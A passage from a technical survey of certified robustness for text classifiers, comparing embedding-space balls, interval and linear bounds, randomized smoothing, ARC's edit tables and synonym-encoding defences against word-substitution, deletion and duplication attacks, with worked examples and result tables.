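The norm, specified by p, determines the ball's shape. The ball is round for p = 2, which gives ordinary straight-line distance, and a cube for p = ∞.

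This is the usual threat model for images. As Casadio and colleagues note, every point in an image classifier's input space is a valid image, so a ball around a photograph contains only valid images. Researchers could apply the same verification tools to text by replacing pixels with word vectors, without a synonym list or a language model. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still uses this approach. It keeps each altered word within a distance ε of the original and looks for the largest ε at which the transformer is robust.

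Balls also make the arithmetic easy. If a linear bound has coefficients a for one word's vector, moving that vector within the ball lowers the bound by at most r‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 2, this is r times the length of a.

### Neither guarantee implies the other

The two-word classifier gives "great film" a logit of 1.8. Moving either word's vector in the worst direction lowers the logit by 3.2 per unit of straight-line distance. If both vectors can move by up to r, the lowest logit is 1.8 − 6.4r, so the classifier is robust on this text for any r below 0.281.

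The substitutes "superb" and "movie" each lie 0.283 from the word they replace, just outside this limit. IBP has certified all four texts, and the lowest true logit among them is 0.9. But if the balls are wide enough to include both substitutes, the lowest logit within them is about −0.01, so even a perfect verifier could not certify the input. At that lowest point, "great" has moved to (0.78, 0.38) and "film" to (−0.02, 0.58). Neither point is the embedding of a word, so nobody could type this input. Replacing "film" with "movie" raises the logit.

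At r = 0.25, the lowest logit is 0.2 and the ball certificate holds. Suppose the attacker's list also allows "grand" for "great", and that the vector for "grand" is (0.2, 0.6). That vector is 0.89 away from "great", which puts it outside the ball. The logit for "grand film" is −0.8, so the attack succeeds even though the ball certificate is correct.

Enlarging the ball to include "grand" also brings in unrelated words such as "film", whose vector is only 0.82 from that of "great". The classifier would then have to classify "film film" as a positive review. With GloVe vectors, too, a ball wide enough for the synonyms of "expensive" can also contain "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

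The mismatch tends to grow with the number of dimensions. A ball lets the attacker move the full distance in the most harmful direction, while a synonym's direction is fixed. If a synonym lay in a random direction in 300 dimensions, its displacement along the most harmful direction would typically be 1/√300, or about 6%, of its distance. Real synonyms don't lie in random directions, but the calculation illustrates how much more harmful the worst point in a ball can be than a word at the same distance.

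### When a ball covers a substitution set

A ball certificate does cover a substitution set if every substitute lies inside the ball. Let dᵢ be the distance to the farthest substitute at position i:

dᵢ = max over w ∈ S(x, i) of ‖φ(w) − φ(xᵢ)‖ₚ

If dᵢ ≤ r at every position and the certificate allows all the words to move at once, the certified region contains every text in B(x). The distances must come from the classifier's own vectors, not from the attacker's table.

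Certificates for single words can't simply be combined. In the "great film" example, either word may move by up to 0.56 if the other stays fixed, but each may move only half as far if both move. With a budget of δ words, the certificate must hold for every choice of δ positions. A sentence of 16 words has 120 pairs of positions, so a budget of two requires 120 calculations if the method handles one pair at a time.

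### One or two words in a transformer

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used balls in embedding space as the threat model in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which presents what they describe as the first verification method for transformers. The method passes linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest of the network. On small models, it took about 25 seconds, compared with 140 to 180 seconds for a fully backward calculation, and the certified radii were almost the same.

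Their main experiments use transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch on Yelp and SST. They removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation because this made the bounds tighter, and they left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly. For each position in a sentence, they computed the largest radius they could certify. They also tried every word in the vocabulary at that position to find the nearest one that changes the predicted label. The table shows average straight-line distances.

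| Transformer | Nearest label-changing word | Certified radius, one word | IBP, one word | Certified radius, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 1.005 | 0.483 | 3.1 · 10⁻⁴ | 0.290 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 1.103 | 0.149 | 2.2 · 10⁻⁷ | 0.078 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7.1 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.035 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.658 | 0.454 | 2.7 · 10⁻⁴ | 0.229 |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.628 | 0.315 | 3.8 · 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 |
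| SST, 3 layers | 0.590 | 0.173 | 6.7 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.083 |

Linear bounds work far better here than IBP, whose radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each layer. But they also loosen with depth. On Yelp, their certified radius falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, although that distance hardly changes.

Loose bounds are only one possible reason for the gap between the first two columns. The ball may also contain a point that changes the label but corresponds to no word, and this point may be closer than the nearest label-changing word. The true safe radius is then smaller than the distance to that word, and no verifier could close the gap. The nearest label-changing word also need not be a synonym. It might be "terrible" in place of "great", which ought to change the label.

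Shi and colleagues don't compare the radii with the distances between synonyms, so the table doesn't show how many synonyms the radii cover. They also use only ten correctly classified test sentences per setting, each with at most 32 words when one position is altered and at most 16 when two are.

### The maximal safe radius

Such methods try to approximate the maximal safe radius, which La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) define in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. It is the largest ε for which the predicted class stays the same everywhere in the ball around a text when only the chosen positions can move. For "great film", it is 0.56 when one word can move. Computing the radius exactly is infeasible for large networks, so the paper gives lower and upper bounds.

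For the lower limit, they adapt two existing tools that use linear bounds, CNN-Cert for CNNs and POPQORN for LSTMs. For the upper limit, they search for a real word that changes the prediction. The search first tries single swaps, then adds swaps of other words to the most promising ones. It draws on the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words and filters them by part of speech. In one example, "odd" lies within the lower limit around "strange", so the swap is safe. "Timeless" lies between the two limits, so the method can't determine whether that swap is safe.

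That undecided zone is usually wide. For single-word swaps on SST with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the lower limit averaged 0.007 of the embedding space's diameter and the upper limit averaged 0.646. On IMDB, the averages were 0.018 and 0.951. Part of the width comes from the averaging, which used the full diameter as the upper limit whenever the search found no label-changing word.

The certified radius also depends strongly on the number of dimensions in the word vectors. With vectors trained for the task on SST, the average lower limit for a CNN fell from 0.278 of the diameter at five dimensions to 0.002 at 100. For some IMDB reviews and very low-dimensional vectors, the lower limit exceeded the diameter. The ball then contains the entire vocabulary, so replacing that word with any other cannot change the classifier's answer. This guarantee is stronger than one for synonyms, although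 it covers only one position at a time.

An upper limit in this setting is not evidence of a synonym error, because the search can replace words with non-synonyms. Replacing "many" with "worst" in a positive IMDB review changed the prediction. In "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", the search replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", which kept each word's class but reversed its meaning.

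La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that the ball contains meaningless texts, and that distance in GloVe is a poor guide to whether a change matters, especially when the vectors are long. They got better results with counter-fitted vectors, which as much as doubled the lower bound when the vectors were short but helped less when they were long.

### Regions around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of vectors and the language those regions are supposed to represent. Few vectors in a verified region correspond to sentences, so a person can't read what the region contains. They also use the term when an embedding places sentences with different meanings close together.

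In one example, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is talking to a machine. If the embeddings of both sentences lie in the same verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives the rephrasing the original's label, which is wrong for it.

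In their experiments, a fixed language model turns each sentence into a single vector, and a small two-layer network with 30 inputs classifies it. One dataset contains questions, some of which ask whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical and non-medical questions. Around each training sentence of the class of interest, they put either a cube, which is a ball for p = ∞, or a box enclosing the vectors of the sentence and several altered versions of it. The alterations include typos, repeated or deleted words, and complete rephrasings.

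To find out how much real language such regions contain, they introduce a measure called generalisability. They generate a large set V of altered sentences, embed them, and count how many fall inside at least one region:

generalisability = (number of vectors in V that lie in some region) / (number of vectors in V)

V has 144,500 sentences for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones. The table compares this measure with the share of regions that two verifiers, ERAN (which uses incomplete bounds) and Marabou (a complete solver), could certify for a normally trained network.

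| Region around each sentence | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot: cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot: box from word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical: cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical: cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical: box from rephrasings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

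The verifiers prove a high percentage of the small medical cubes, but these cubes contain only ten of the 11,209 altered sentences. Wider cubes contain many more of the sentences, but most of the proofs fail. The boxes do better on both measures. The medical boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the larger cubes, yet the verifiers prove more of them, so size alone can't explain the result.

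However, generalisability doesn't depend on the network or the verifier, so it counts sentences in all the regions, including those without a proof. The 47.67% for the robot boxes therefore overstates the share of altered sentences with a guarantee, because Marabou proved fewer than one in eight of these boxes. If the proved boxes were typical, the guaranteed share would be roughly 6%. The comparison also favours the boxes somewhat, since they were built using the same kinds of alterations as those in V. The measure also assumes that the alterations preserve meaning, which deleting a random word may not.

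Using sentence vectors creates another obstacle for synonym certificates. The language model must embed each reworded sentence to determine whether it lies in a ball, and B(x) usually contains far too many sentences to try. With word vectors, a table shows in advance which substitutes lie in a ball.

### Synonyms as random noise

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, also gives a certified radius when the noise is Gaussian. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, apply it directly to word vectors in their method, Text-RS. On IMDB, they measured how far each word lies from its first four synonyms and found that the distances cluster around similar averages. They conclude that random noise of about this size can stand in for synonym swaps. They train the network on noisy vectors, which act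 as "virtual words", and add a loss that pulls synonyms together.

Suppose the leading class gets a vote share of at least p_A under the noise and every other class at most p_B. For noise of standard deviation σ on one word, the vote can't change as long as that word moves by less than

r = σK, with K = ½ [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ],

which equals the CISS radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) if p_B = 1 − p_A. To say anything about the word's synonyms, one must still show that r exceeds the distance dᵢ to the farthest of them. For k replaced words, Zhang, Yao and colleagues require

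σᵢ ≥ √k · dᵢ / K at every position.

(They define the quantity under the root as a share of the words, but the formula matches their one-word result only if that quantity is the number of words.) The condition works because distance is measured relative to the noise. It makes each (dᵢ/σᵢ)² at most K²/k, so the k terms sum to at most K².

More noise lets the formula cover more distant synonyms, but it also makes the vote less clear, which lowers K. In 300 dimensions, noise of standard deviation σ typically moves a vector by about 17σ, so noise with σᵢ = dᵢ moves a word about 17 times as far as its farthest synonym. At this noise level, the condition becomes K ≥ √k. With two classes, one swap requires a vote share of 84.1%, four swaps require 97.7%, and 16 swaps require 99.997%.

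Sampling also limits these shares. CISS uses 30,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.1%, so even a unanimous vote proves only that the share is at least 99.977%. That is enough to certify robustness to 12 swaps, while an IMDB review has 229 words on average.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that heavy noise is hard to train with, so they let the network learn a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the noise on each word. This may help accuracy, but the training loss doesn't enforce the condition on σᵢ. At prediction time, they test whether one class clearly leads the vote, not whether the radius reaches the synonyms. They also suggest a smaller radius that covers only a share t of a word's synonyms and describe it as protection with probability t, but an attacker can choose a synonym outside that radius.

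The main results for Text-RS are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies. With Text-RS, a CNN on IMDB keeps at least 80.6% accuracy under each of five attacks, compared with 77.4% for IBP training in the same experiment. This makes Text-RS a strong empirical defence.

Ye, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *UniT*, make the missing comparison part of the certificate. They add Gaussian noise to BERT's word vectors, join all the vectors of a text into one long vector, and calculate how far synonym swaps can move it:

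R̂ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

As in CISS, the text is certified if R̂ is no larger than the smoothing radius R. Here R̂ can be computed exactly from the farthest substitute at each position, so IBP isn't needed to bound it.

But the ball of radius R̂ is still much larger than the substitution set. If each of 100 words has its farthest synonym at distance 1, R̂ is 10. The certificate must then cover the case in which one word moves by 10 and the rest don't move, even though no synonym swap can move a word by more than 1.

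The training loss of CISS penalises the network when R is too small compared with R̂. When Ye, Yin and colleagues replaced R̂ in this loss with a much lower value on Yelp, accuracy rose from 93.88% to 96.34%, but certified accuracy fell from 88.60% to 0.78%. The network classified almost every text correctly under noise, but the radius R was rarely large enough to cover a text's synonyms.

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) call a certified radius "practical" only if it corresponds to a change of words. Of the eight methods they compare, they give this label only to SAFER, which samples real synonyms, and to their own. They do not give it to CISS, although its comparison with R̂ connects the radius to a particular synonym list.

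### Where balls are useful

Using a radius doesn't require choosing a lexicon. Once the radius is computed for a position, one can check any list of substitutes against it, including one written later, and every word inside the ball is safe to swap in at that position. A certificate built from a fixed list covers a new word only if the word lies in the enclosing region. Balls also apply to words without listed synonyms, which a substitution set leaves unchanged.

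Radii can also show which words a prediction depends on. Shi and colleagues ranked the words in 100 SST sentences by certified radius divided by the length of the word's vector. An independent measure of a word's importance is how far its own sentiment rating in the treebank is from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2. The words with the smallest radii scored 0.57 on average, and those with the largest scored 0.01. Ranking by gradient size gave 0.47 for the words ranked most important and 0.40 for those ranked least important, so it was much worse at finding the unimportant words.

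Balls may be most useful for training, because gradient steps can search a ball without a list of substitutes. Casadio and colleagues trained networks adversarially on the cubes with ε = 0.05 and then tried to verify the boxes built from real sentences.

| Training | Robot boxes, ERAN | Robot boxes, Marabou | Medical boxes, ERAN | Medical boxes, Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.80% | 11.69% | 50.09% | 61.57% |
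| Augmentation with altered sentences | 0.24% | 11.30% | 28.59% | 38.22% |
| Adversarial, on cubes | 10.16% | 41.93% | 59.76% | 66.22% |
| Adversarial, on the boxes | 10.75% | 45.12% | 57.36% | 82.24% |

Training on cubes gave results close to those from training on the boxes in three of the four comparisons. Accuracy on unaltered test text fell only from 93.57% to 92.24% on the robot questions and rose slightly on the medical ones. A developer can therefore train with balls and still verify the classifier on regions built from actual sentences.

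## Certifying against programmable sets of word transformations

Substitution sets and balls around word vectors cover only attacks that keep the number of words in a text the same. An attacker can also delete "the" or repeat a word, and few readers would notice. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) gives an example in which a normally trained classifier correctly labelled "this is pretty dicey material" negative, but switched to positive when an attacker changed "is" to "becomes" and doubled "pretty" and the full stop.

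### Writing down the allowed edits

The same three researchers had already designed a small language for such threat models. In Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, a transformation T is a pair (φ, f). The match condition φ picks out the words or phrases that T applies to, and the rewrite f lists what may replace them. A specification is a list of transformations, each with its own budget:

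S = { (T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ) }

The word-level experiments use three transformations:

- Synonym substitution matches any word with a listed synonym and replaces it with that synonym.
- Stop-word deletion matches "and", "the", "a", "to" and "of" and replaces them with nothing.
- Duplication matches any word and replaces it with two copies of itself.

To produce a variant, the attacker chooses non-overlapping matches in the original text, at most δᵢ for each Tᵢ, and rewrites them all at once. No rewrite can act on the output of another, so the attacker can't reach a synonym of a synonym by substituting twice. The attacker also can't both duplicate and replace the same word.

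Suppose that in the text "the great film succeeds", the words "great", "film" and "succeeds" have two synonyms each. The attacker may replace at most two of these words and may also delete "the". There is one way to replace nothing, 3 · 2 = 6 ways to replace one word, and 3 · 2 · 2 = 12 ways to replace two, for a total of 19. Each of these is possible with or without "the", so B(x) has 19 · 2 = 38 members, half with four words and half with three.

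A transformation can match more than one word. For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues wrote a specification that swaps "this is" with "it is", drops "one of" from "one of the most", and repeats exclamation marks.

### Searching some edits and bounding the others

The 2020 paper uses the language in a training method called A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training). Interval bounds work well for synonyms but are hard to apply to a set of texts with different lengths. A3T therefore uses a specification split by hand into two parts. In the word-level experiments, it searches over deletions and duplications and uses interval bounds for synonym swaps.

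For each training text, A3T searches for the most harmful deletions and duplications, either with HotFlip or by trying them all, and keeps two altered texts. It then builds the stretched simplex of Huang and colleagues around each one to cover the synonyms, and uses IBP to compute the worst-case loss. The network trains on the larger of the two losses. If the bounded part contains several kinds of edit, the stretching factor is the sum of their budgets.

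For each text that the search keeps, the interval bound provably covers every allowed synonym swap, but it does not cover the deletions and duplications that the search discarded. In the "great film" example, the search has only two texts, with and without "the", so keeping both covers all 38 variants. With ten deletable words, A3T would still keep only two texts, and a deletion that looks harmless alone may be the worst one when combined with a swap. The loss can therefore be higher or lower than the true worst case.

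Zhang and colleagues therefore check every variant of each test text rather than report certified accuracy. The table shows the resulting robust accuracy for a CNN on the two-class SST, with up to two edits of each kind.

| Training | Deletions, synonyms | Duplications, synonyms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64.4% | 47.9% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial, HotFlip | 68.3% | 56.0% | 51.0% |
| A3T, trying all searched edits | 71.2% | 62.7% | 59.8% |

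Clean accuracy fell from 82.4% with normal training to between 77.7% and 79.9% with A3T. Duplications lower accuracy more than deletions do, probably because the attacker can duplicate any word but delete only five. Raising the duplication budget from one to four lowered the robust accuracy of an A3T network by 11.4 points, while the same increase in the synonym budget lowered it by 1.9 points. The synonym attack was rather weak because each word had only one synonym in these experiments, its closest match in PPDB with the same part of speech.

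The 2020 paper compares A3T with interval training alone for only two character edits, both of which preserve length: swapping neighbouring characters and replacing a character with one from an adjacent key. On AG News, both methods had a robust accuracy of about 87%. On SST, interval training reached 47.0%, which the paper describes as much lower than A3T. But its table lists 35.2% for A3T with HotFlip and 48.7% with full search, and the second figure looks like a misprint for 38.7%, which fits the gain printed beside it and three averages in the text. If so, interval training was more robust on SST, although its clean accuracy was only 58.8%, compared with 70.2% for A3T with full search.

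### Why deletions break the boxes

Deleting one word moves every later word forward by one position. If a method keeps one box per position, the box for position 2 has to contain the original second word, the original third word and the synonyms of both. With two deletions, it has to contain three neighbouring words and their synonyms. These boxes are large because they span unrelated words, and together they allow texts that repeat or skip words arbitrarily.

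A toy recurrent network makes the problem visible. Its state is a single number h, which starts at 0, and reading a word w changes it to h/2 + φ(w). The text is "the great film", and the word vectors are also single numbers:

- the: 0.4
- great: 1.0, with the synonym superb: 0.8
- film: 0.4, with the synonym movie: 0.2

The attacker may make one swap and may delete "the", which gives six texts. Their final states range from 0.7 for "great movie" to 1.0 for the original. With one box per position, position 1 covers [0.4, 1.0], position 2 covers [0.2, 1.0], and position 3 covers [0.2, 0.4] or is missing. These boxes give an interval of [0.4, 1.5] for the final state, more than three times as wide as the true range.

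### A table indexed by position and edits used

The method of the 2021 paper, Abstract Recursive Certification (ARC), tracks positions in the original text instead. Let H(j, s, d) be a box that contains every state the network can reach after the attacker has dealt with the first j original words, using exactly s substitutions and d deletions. The attacker either kept word j, replaced it or deleted it, so H(j, s, d) is the smallest box that contains these three:

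- keep: LSTM( xⱼ , H(j−1, s, d) )
- replace: LSTM( box of the substitutes for xⱼ , H(j−1, s−1, d) )
- delete: H(j−1, s, d−1)

The second box, for substitution, applies only if xⱼ has substitutes, and the third, for deletion, only if xⱼ is a stop word. The interval rules for LSTMs give the first two boxes. Deletion needs no computation, since the network doesn't process the word and its state doesn't change. The table starts with H(0, 0, 0), the network's initial state.

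Here is the table for the toy network.

| Last original word dealt with | No edits | 1 swap | 1 deletion | 1 swap, 1 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.4 | – | 0 | – |
| great | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| film | 1.0 | [0.8, 0.9] | 0.9 | [0.7, 0.8] |

The entry [0.8, 0.9] combines two cases. "Film" after "superb" gives 1.0/2 + 0.4 = 0.9, and "movie" after "great" gives 1.2/2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The smallest box around the whole last row is [0.7, 1.0], which is exact. IBP without a swap budget would also have to allow "superb movie" after a deletion, which reduces the lower bound to 0.6.

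Other rewrites fit the same scheme. In general, a transformation that matches several words continues from the entry before the match, with one unit less of its own budget, and the network then reads the replacement. For a duplication, it reads xⱼ twice. (Zhang and colleagues also index the table by the length of the altered text, but the position and the edits used already determine it.)

The table is sound because every altered text corresponds to one sequence of keep, replace and delete decisions, and each step encloses all the states that its decision can produce. It is usually not exact, because joining intervals such as [1, 2] and [10, 12] into [1, 12] adds many states that no text reaches, and later steps propagate them.

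### Cost

For the 38 variants of "the great film succeeds", checking each text separately takes 133 LSTM steps. Computing each shared beginning once reduces this to 63. The table takes 23 interval steps, each requiring about as much computation as two ordinary steps.

The table reduces computation only slightly here but greatly for long texts, because the work needed to fill it is proportional to their length. Zhang and colleagues give the number of LSTM evaluations as O(length · n · δ₁δ₂⋯δₙ) for n kinds of edit. Allowing up to two substitutions and two deletions requires nine entries per word and at most two evaluations per entry, so an average IMDB review of 229 words takes about 4,100 interval evaluations. The method scales poorly with the number of kinds of edit because their budgets multiply. Six kinds, each with a budget of two, would need 3⁶ = 729 entries per word.

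Xu and colleagues count swaps in much the same way, but only in the last step, after linear bounds have reduced each word's effect to a number that can be added to the others. The 2021 paper calls their method a special case of ARC. That is accurate for the counting, but ARC uses intervals instead of linear bounds.

### What ARC certifies

ARC's bounds can also be used for certified training. The next table shows results on SST with up to two edits of each kind. The LSTM predicts one of two classes, and the Tree-LSTM, which combines word vectors along a sentence's parse tree, predicts one of five. "Exact" is the robust accuracy found by enumerating all variants.

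| Network and edits | Normal, clean | Normal, exact | ARC, clean | ARC, exact | ARC, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, deletions and synonyms | 84.6% | 68.9% | 82.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| LSTM, duplications and synonyms | 84.6% | 55.1% | 80.2% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| LSTM, deletions and duplications | 84.6% | 65.2% | 82.6% | 74.6% | 69.4% |
| Tree-LSTM, deletions and synonyms | 50.3% | 33.8% | 46.4% | 41.9% | 30.9% |
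| Tree-LSTM, duplications and synonyms | 50.3% | 17.9% | 46.1% | 37.6% | 17.1% |
| Tree-LSTM, deletions and duplications | 50.3% | 25.7% | 46.5% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

For the normally trained networks, ARC certified at most 4.6% of the sentences in any row. After training with ARC, the certified figures are 4.5 to 8.6 points below the true robustness for the LSTM and up to 20.8 points below it for the Tree-LSTM. With five classes, the most common one must contain at least a fifth of the sentences, so a classifier that always predicts that class would beat the last two certified figures. The Tree-LSTMs are robust on about 40% of the sentences, but ARC can't prove it. This may be because, at each branching of the tree, ARC has to join the boxes for every way of dividing the edits between the two branches.

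The 2021 paper reports that LSTMs trained with ARC are more robust than CNNs trained with A3T using HotFlip, by 6.8 points for deletions with synonyms and 6.3 for duplications with synonyms. These margins shrink to 5.8 and 1.3 points against the better A3T results in the earlier table. Part of the remaining difference comes from the architecture, because the normally trained LSTM was more robust than the normally trained CNN by 4.5 and 7.2 points.

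Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods, searching over some edits in training and using ARC's table for the others. For duplications and synonyms, searching over the synonyms and bounding the duplications raised exact robust accuracy from 64.0% to 66.7% but lowered certified accuracy from 55.4% to 15.9%. The certificates depend on training with the full bound, even where that doesn't produce the most robust network.

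### Comparison with IBP when only synonyms change

ARC can also certify plain synonym substitution, which allows a direct comparison with older methods. The table shows results for BiLSTMs on IMDB with at most one or two swaps. The IBP network follows Jia and colleagues and is trained against unlimited swaps. ARC computed the certified figures for all four networks.

| Training | Clean | 1 swap, exact | 1 swap, certified | 2 swaps, exact | 2 swaps, certified |
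|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, no budget | 76.8% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| ASCC | 82.8% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| ARC, budget of 1 | 87.7% | 82.6% | 77.8% | – | – |
| ARC, budget of 2 | 86.3% | – | – | 78.2% | 71.0% |

Training against one or two swaps raises clean accuracy by about ten points, so much of IBP's accuracy loss on long reviews comes from defending against every word changing at once. On short SST sentences, Xu and colleagues had found that the number of allowed swaps hardly mattered. The comparison isn't entirely fair to IBP, because its network was trained to resist a much stronger attacker.

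On SST with three swaps, the LSTM trained with ARC has a certified accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 44.5% for the CNN that Huang and colleagues trained with their simplex and IBP. The exact robust accuracies are almost equal, at 77.9% and 76.5%, so most of ARC's advantage here is in proving robustness.

Tighter bounds can still certify more sentences on networks that had no certified training. POPQORN, which uses linear bounds, certified 28 of 100 SST sentences for a normally trained LSTM, while ARC certified 5. But POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, compared with 0.17 seconds for ARC. On the network trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22 sentences and crashed on 45, while ARC certified 67. POPQORN was also at a disadvantage because it had to use a ball wide enough to contain all the synonyms.

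For the same BiLSTM, the smoothing method of Ye and colleagues certified 86.7% of IMDB reviews against two swaps, while ARC certified 79.6%. The smoothing method's guarantee is statistical and covers only substitutions.

### Does ARC stop working after two substitutions?

Bouri and Saoud write that ARC is effective only up to two substitutions and that its performance degrades significantly beyond that. They make this claim in their introduction without giving a figure, and their main comparison tables omit ARC. The 2021 paper provides some evidence on this from tests on SST, in which two LSTMs trained for up to two edits of each kind were evaluated with other edit budgets. The table shows their certified accuracy.

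| Edits, up to δ of each kind | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 4 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | 75.2% | 72.5% | 72.2% | – | – |
| Duplications and synonyms | 63.7% | 55.4% | 49.5% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

In the first row, the certified share barely changes between two and three edits of each kind. In the second row, it falls steeply, and from δ = 3 it is no better than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Duplications are a likelier cause of this decline than the synonyms, because both rows include synonyms and A3T's networks also lost far more from extra duplications than from extra swaps. The result of 73.3% for three swaps alone also supports this explanation.

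When only substitutions are allowed, ARC can't break down suddenly as the swap budget grows. Each of its boxes lies inside the box that plain IBP computes at the same word, because IBP allows every swap. ARC therefore certifies every text that IBP certifies, whatever the budget, so a network's certified accuracy is never lower under ARC than under IBP.

The claim of a limit at two substitutions is wrong for short sentences but has more support on long reviews. Going from one swap to two lowered ARC's certified accuracy on IMDB from 77.8% to 71.0%, with a separate network trained for each budget. Exact robust accuracy fell by 4.4 points, so about two thirds of the drop was a real loss of robustness. The 2021 paper has no IMDB result for three or more swaps, so the claim remains untested on long reviews.

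### Voting after random deletions

ARC relies on the way LSTMs and similar models process text word by word. Later work on edits that change a text's length has often used randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier. *Text-CRS*, by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, treats an inserted word as two changes, a reordering of positions and a new vector in one of them. It certifies the insertion if both changes stay within jointly computed limits.

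*CERT-ED* (2024) has a simpler construction. It classifies many copies of the text, each with words deleted at random, and takes a vote. Its certificate covers any text within a certain edit distance, the number of words an attacker has to insert, delete or replace. Suppose the method deletes each word with probability 0.9, and the correct class gets 95% of the vote. If the attacker inserts three words, all three are deleted with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and the classifier then gets the same input as it would have without the attack. The correct class therefore keeps at least 0.73 · 95%, or about 69%, of the vote.

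The same reasoning gives at least 93% after the attacker deletes three words and 68% after three replacements. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which builds on this certificate, also finds that replacements are the worst case.

*CERT-ED* was more accurate on four of five datasets than RanMASK, an earlier smoothing method that masks words at random, and its certificates covered more texts. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, which makes sense because a long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short sentence and still be recognisably positive.

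Edit distance counts edits regardless of which words they involve, so a certificate for one insertion covers inserting "not" as well as repeating "pretty". ARC's specifications can exclude edits that change the meaning, such as inserting "not", but someone must first list the harmless edits.

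## Mapping synonyms to one code before classification

Mapping synonyms to one code removes synonym swaps before the text reaches the network. The method divides the vocabulary into classes of synonyms, gives each class a code, and replaces every word with the code of its class. If "great" and "superb" share one code and "film" and "movie" share another, all four versions of "great film" become the same two codes. This approach is simpler than interval bounds, linear bounds and smoothing, which let a swap change the network's input and then limit the effect on its output.

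Let c(w) be the code of word w, E(x) = c(x₁) … c(xₙ) the encoded text, and g a classifier trained on encoded texts. Assume that every allowed substitute has the same code as the original word, so c(w) = c(xᵢ) for every w in S(x, i). Then for any x̃ in B(x),

c(x̃ᵢ) = c(xᵢ) at every position i, so E(x̃) = E(x),

and therefore g(E(x̃)) = g(E(x)).

Replacing a word with a synonym from the same class doesn't change the classifier's input, so the altered text gets the same answer as the original, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. The proof needs no bounds and uses no property of the classifier g, which can be BERT or any other model. It also covers an attacker who replaces the same word several times, because each replacement stays in the same class.

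Everything depends on the assumption about the codes, which is hard to satisfy for real synonyms.

### One class for "good" and "bad"

If b may replace a, and c may replace b, then all three words must have the same code, even if a and c are not synonyms. Jia and colleagues found 19,122 words linked through chains of neighbours, including "good" and "bad", and all of these would get the same code. They make up about three quarters of the words in their vocabulary that have any neighbours.

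*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) shows that the problem also arises without codes. The paper covers classifiers that identify a program's author, and attackers who rewrite the program without changing what it does, for example by turning a for-loop into a while-loop. Its theory applies to any set of allowed changes. Two texts are linked if an allowed change turns one into the other, and a classifier is robust at every text in a connected group only if it gives the whole group one label. Otherwise, the label would change somewhere along the path between two texts in the group, and the classifier would not be robust there.

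Any classifier that separates "a good film" from "a bad film" must therefore be non-robust at some text on the chain of swaps between them. Certified training allows this because it requires robustness only around the training texts, and the non-robust texts may be wordings that rarely occur. Merging the whole chain into one code prevents these failures by giving every text on the chain the same label, so the classifier can no longer separate the two phrases.

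Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues also prove that allowing one more change never raises the best accuracy merging can achieve. The change lowers that accuracy if it joins two groups whose most common labels differ. Merging can also lose more accuracy than necessary when changes work in only one direction. Suppose a rare text can turn into either of two common texts with different labels, but neither can turn back. The classifier with the highest robust accuracy would label both common texts correctly and accept errors on the rare one, but merging forces all three to share a label.

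### Cutting a chain of four words

The alternative is to split chains across several codes and accept that some words will have a different code from their substitutes. Suppose "excellent", "good", "decent" and "mediocre" form a chain in which each word can be exchanged only with the words next to it. Of 100 one-word reviews, 70 are positive (20 "excellent", 40 "good" and 10 "decent") and 30 are negative (all "mediocre"). The classifier gives each code the most common label among its reviews.

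| Classes | Reviews whose code cannot change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four words together | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| excellent, good, decent / mediocre | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| excellent, good / decent, mediocre | 50% | 90% | 50% |
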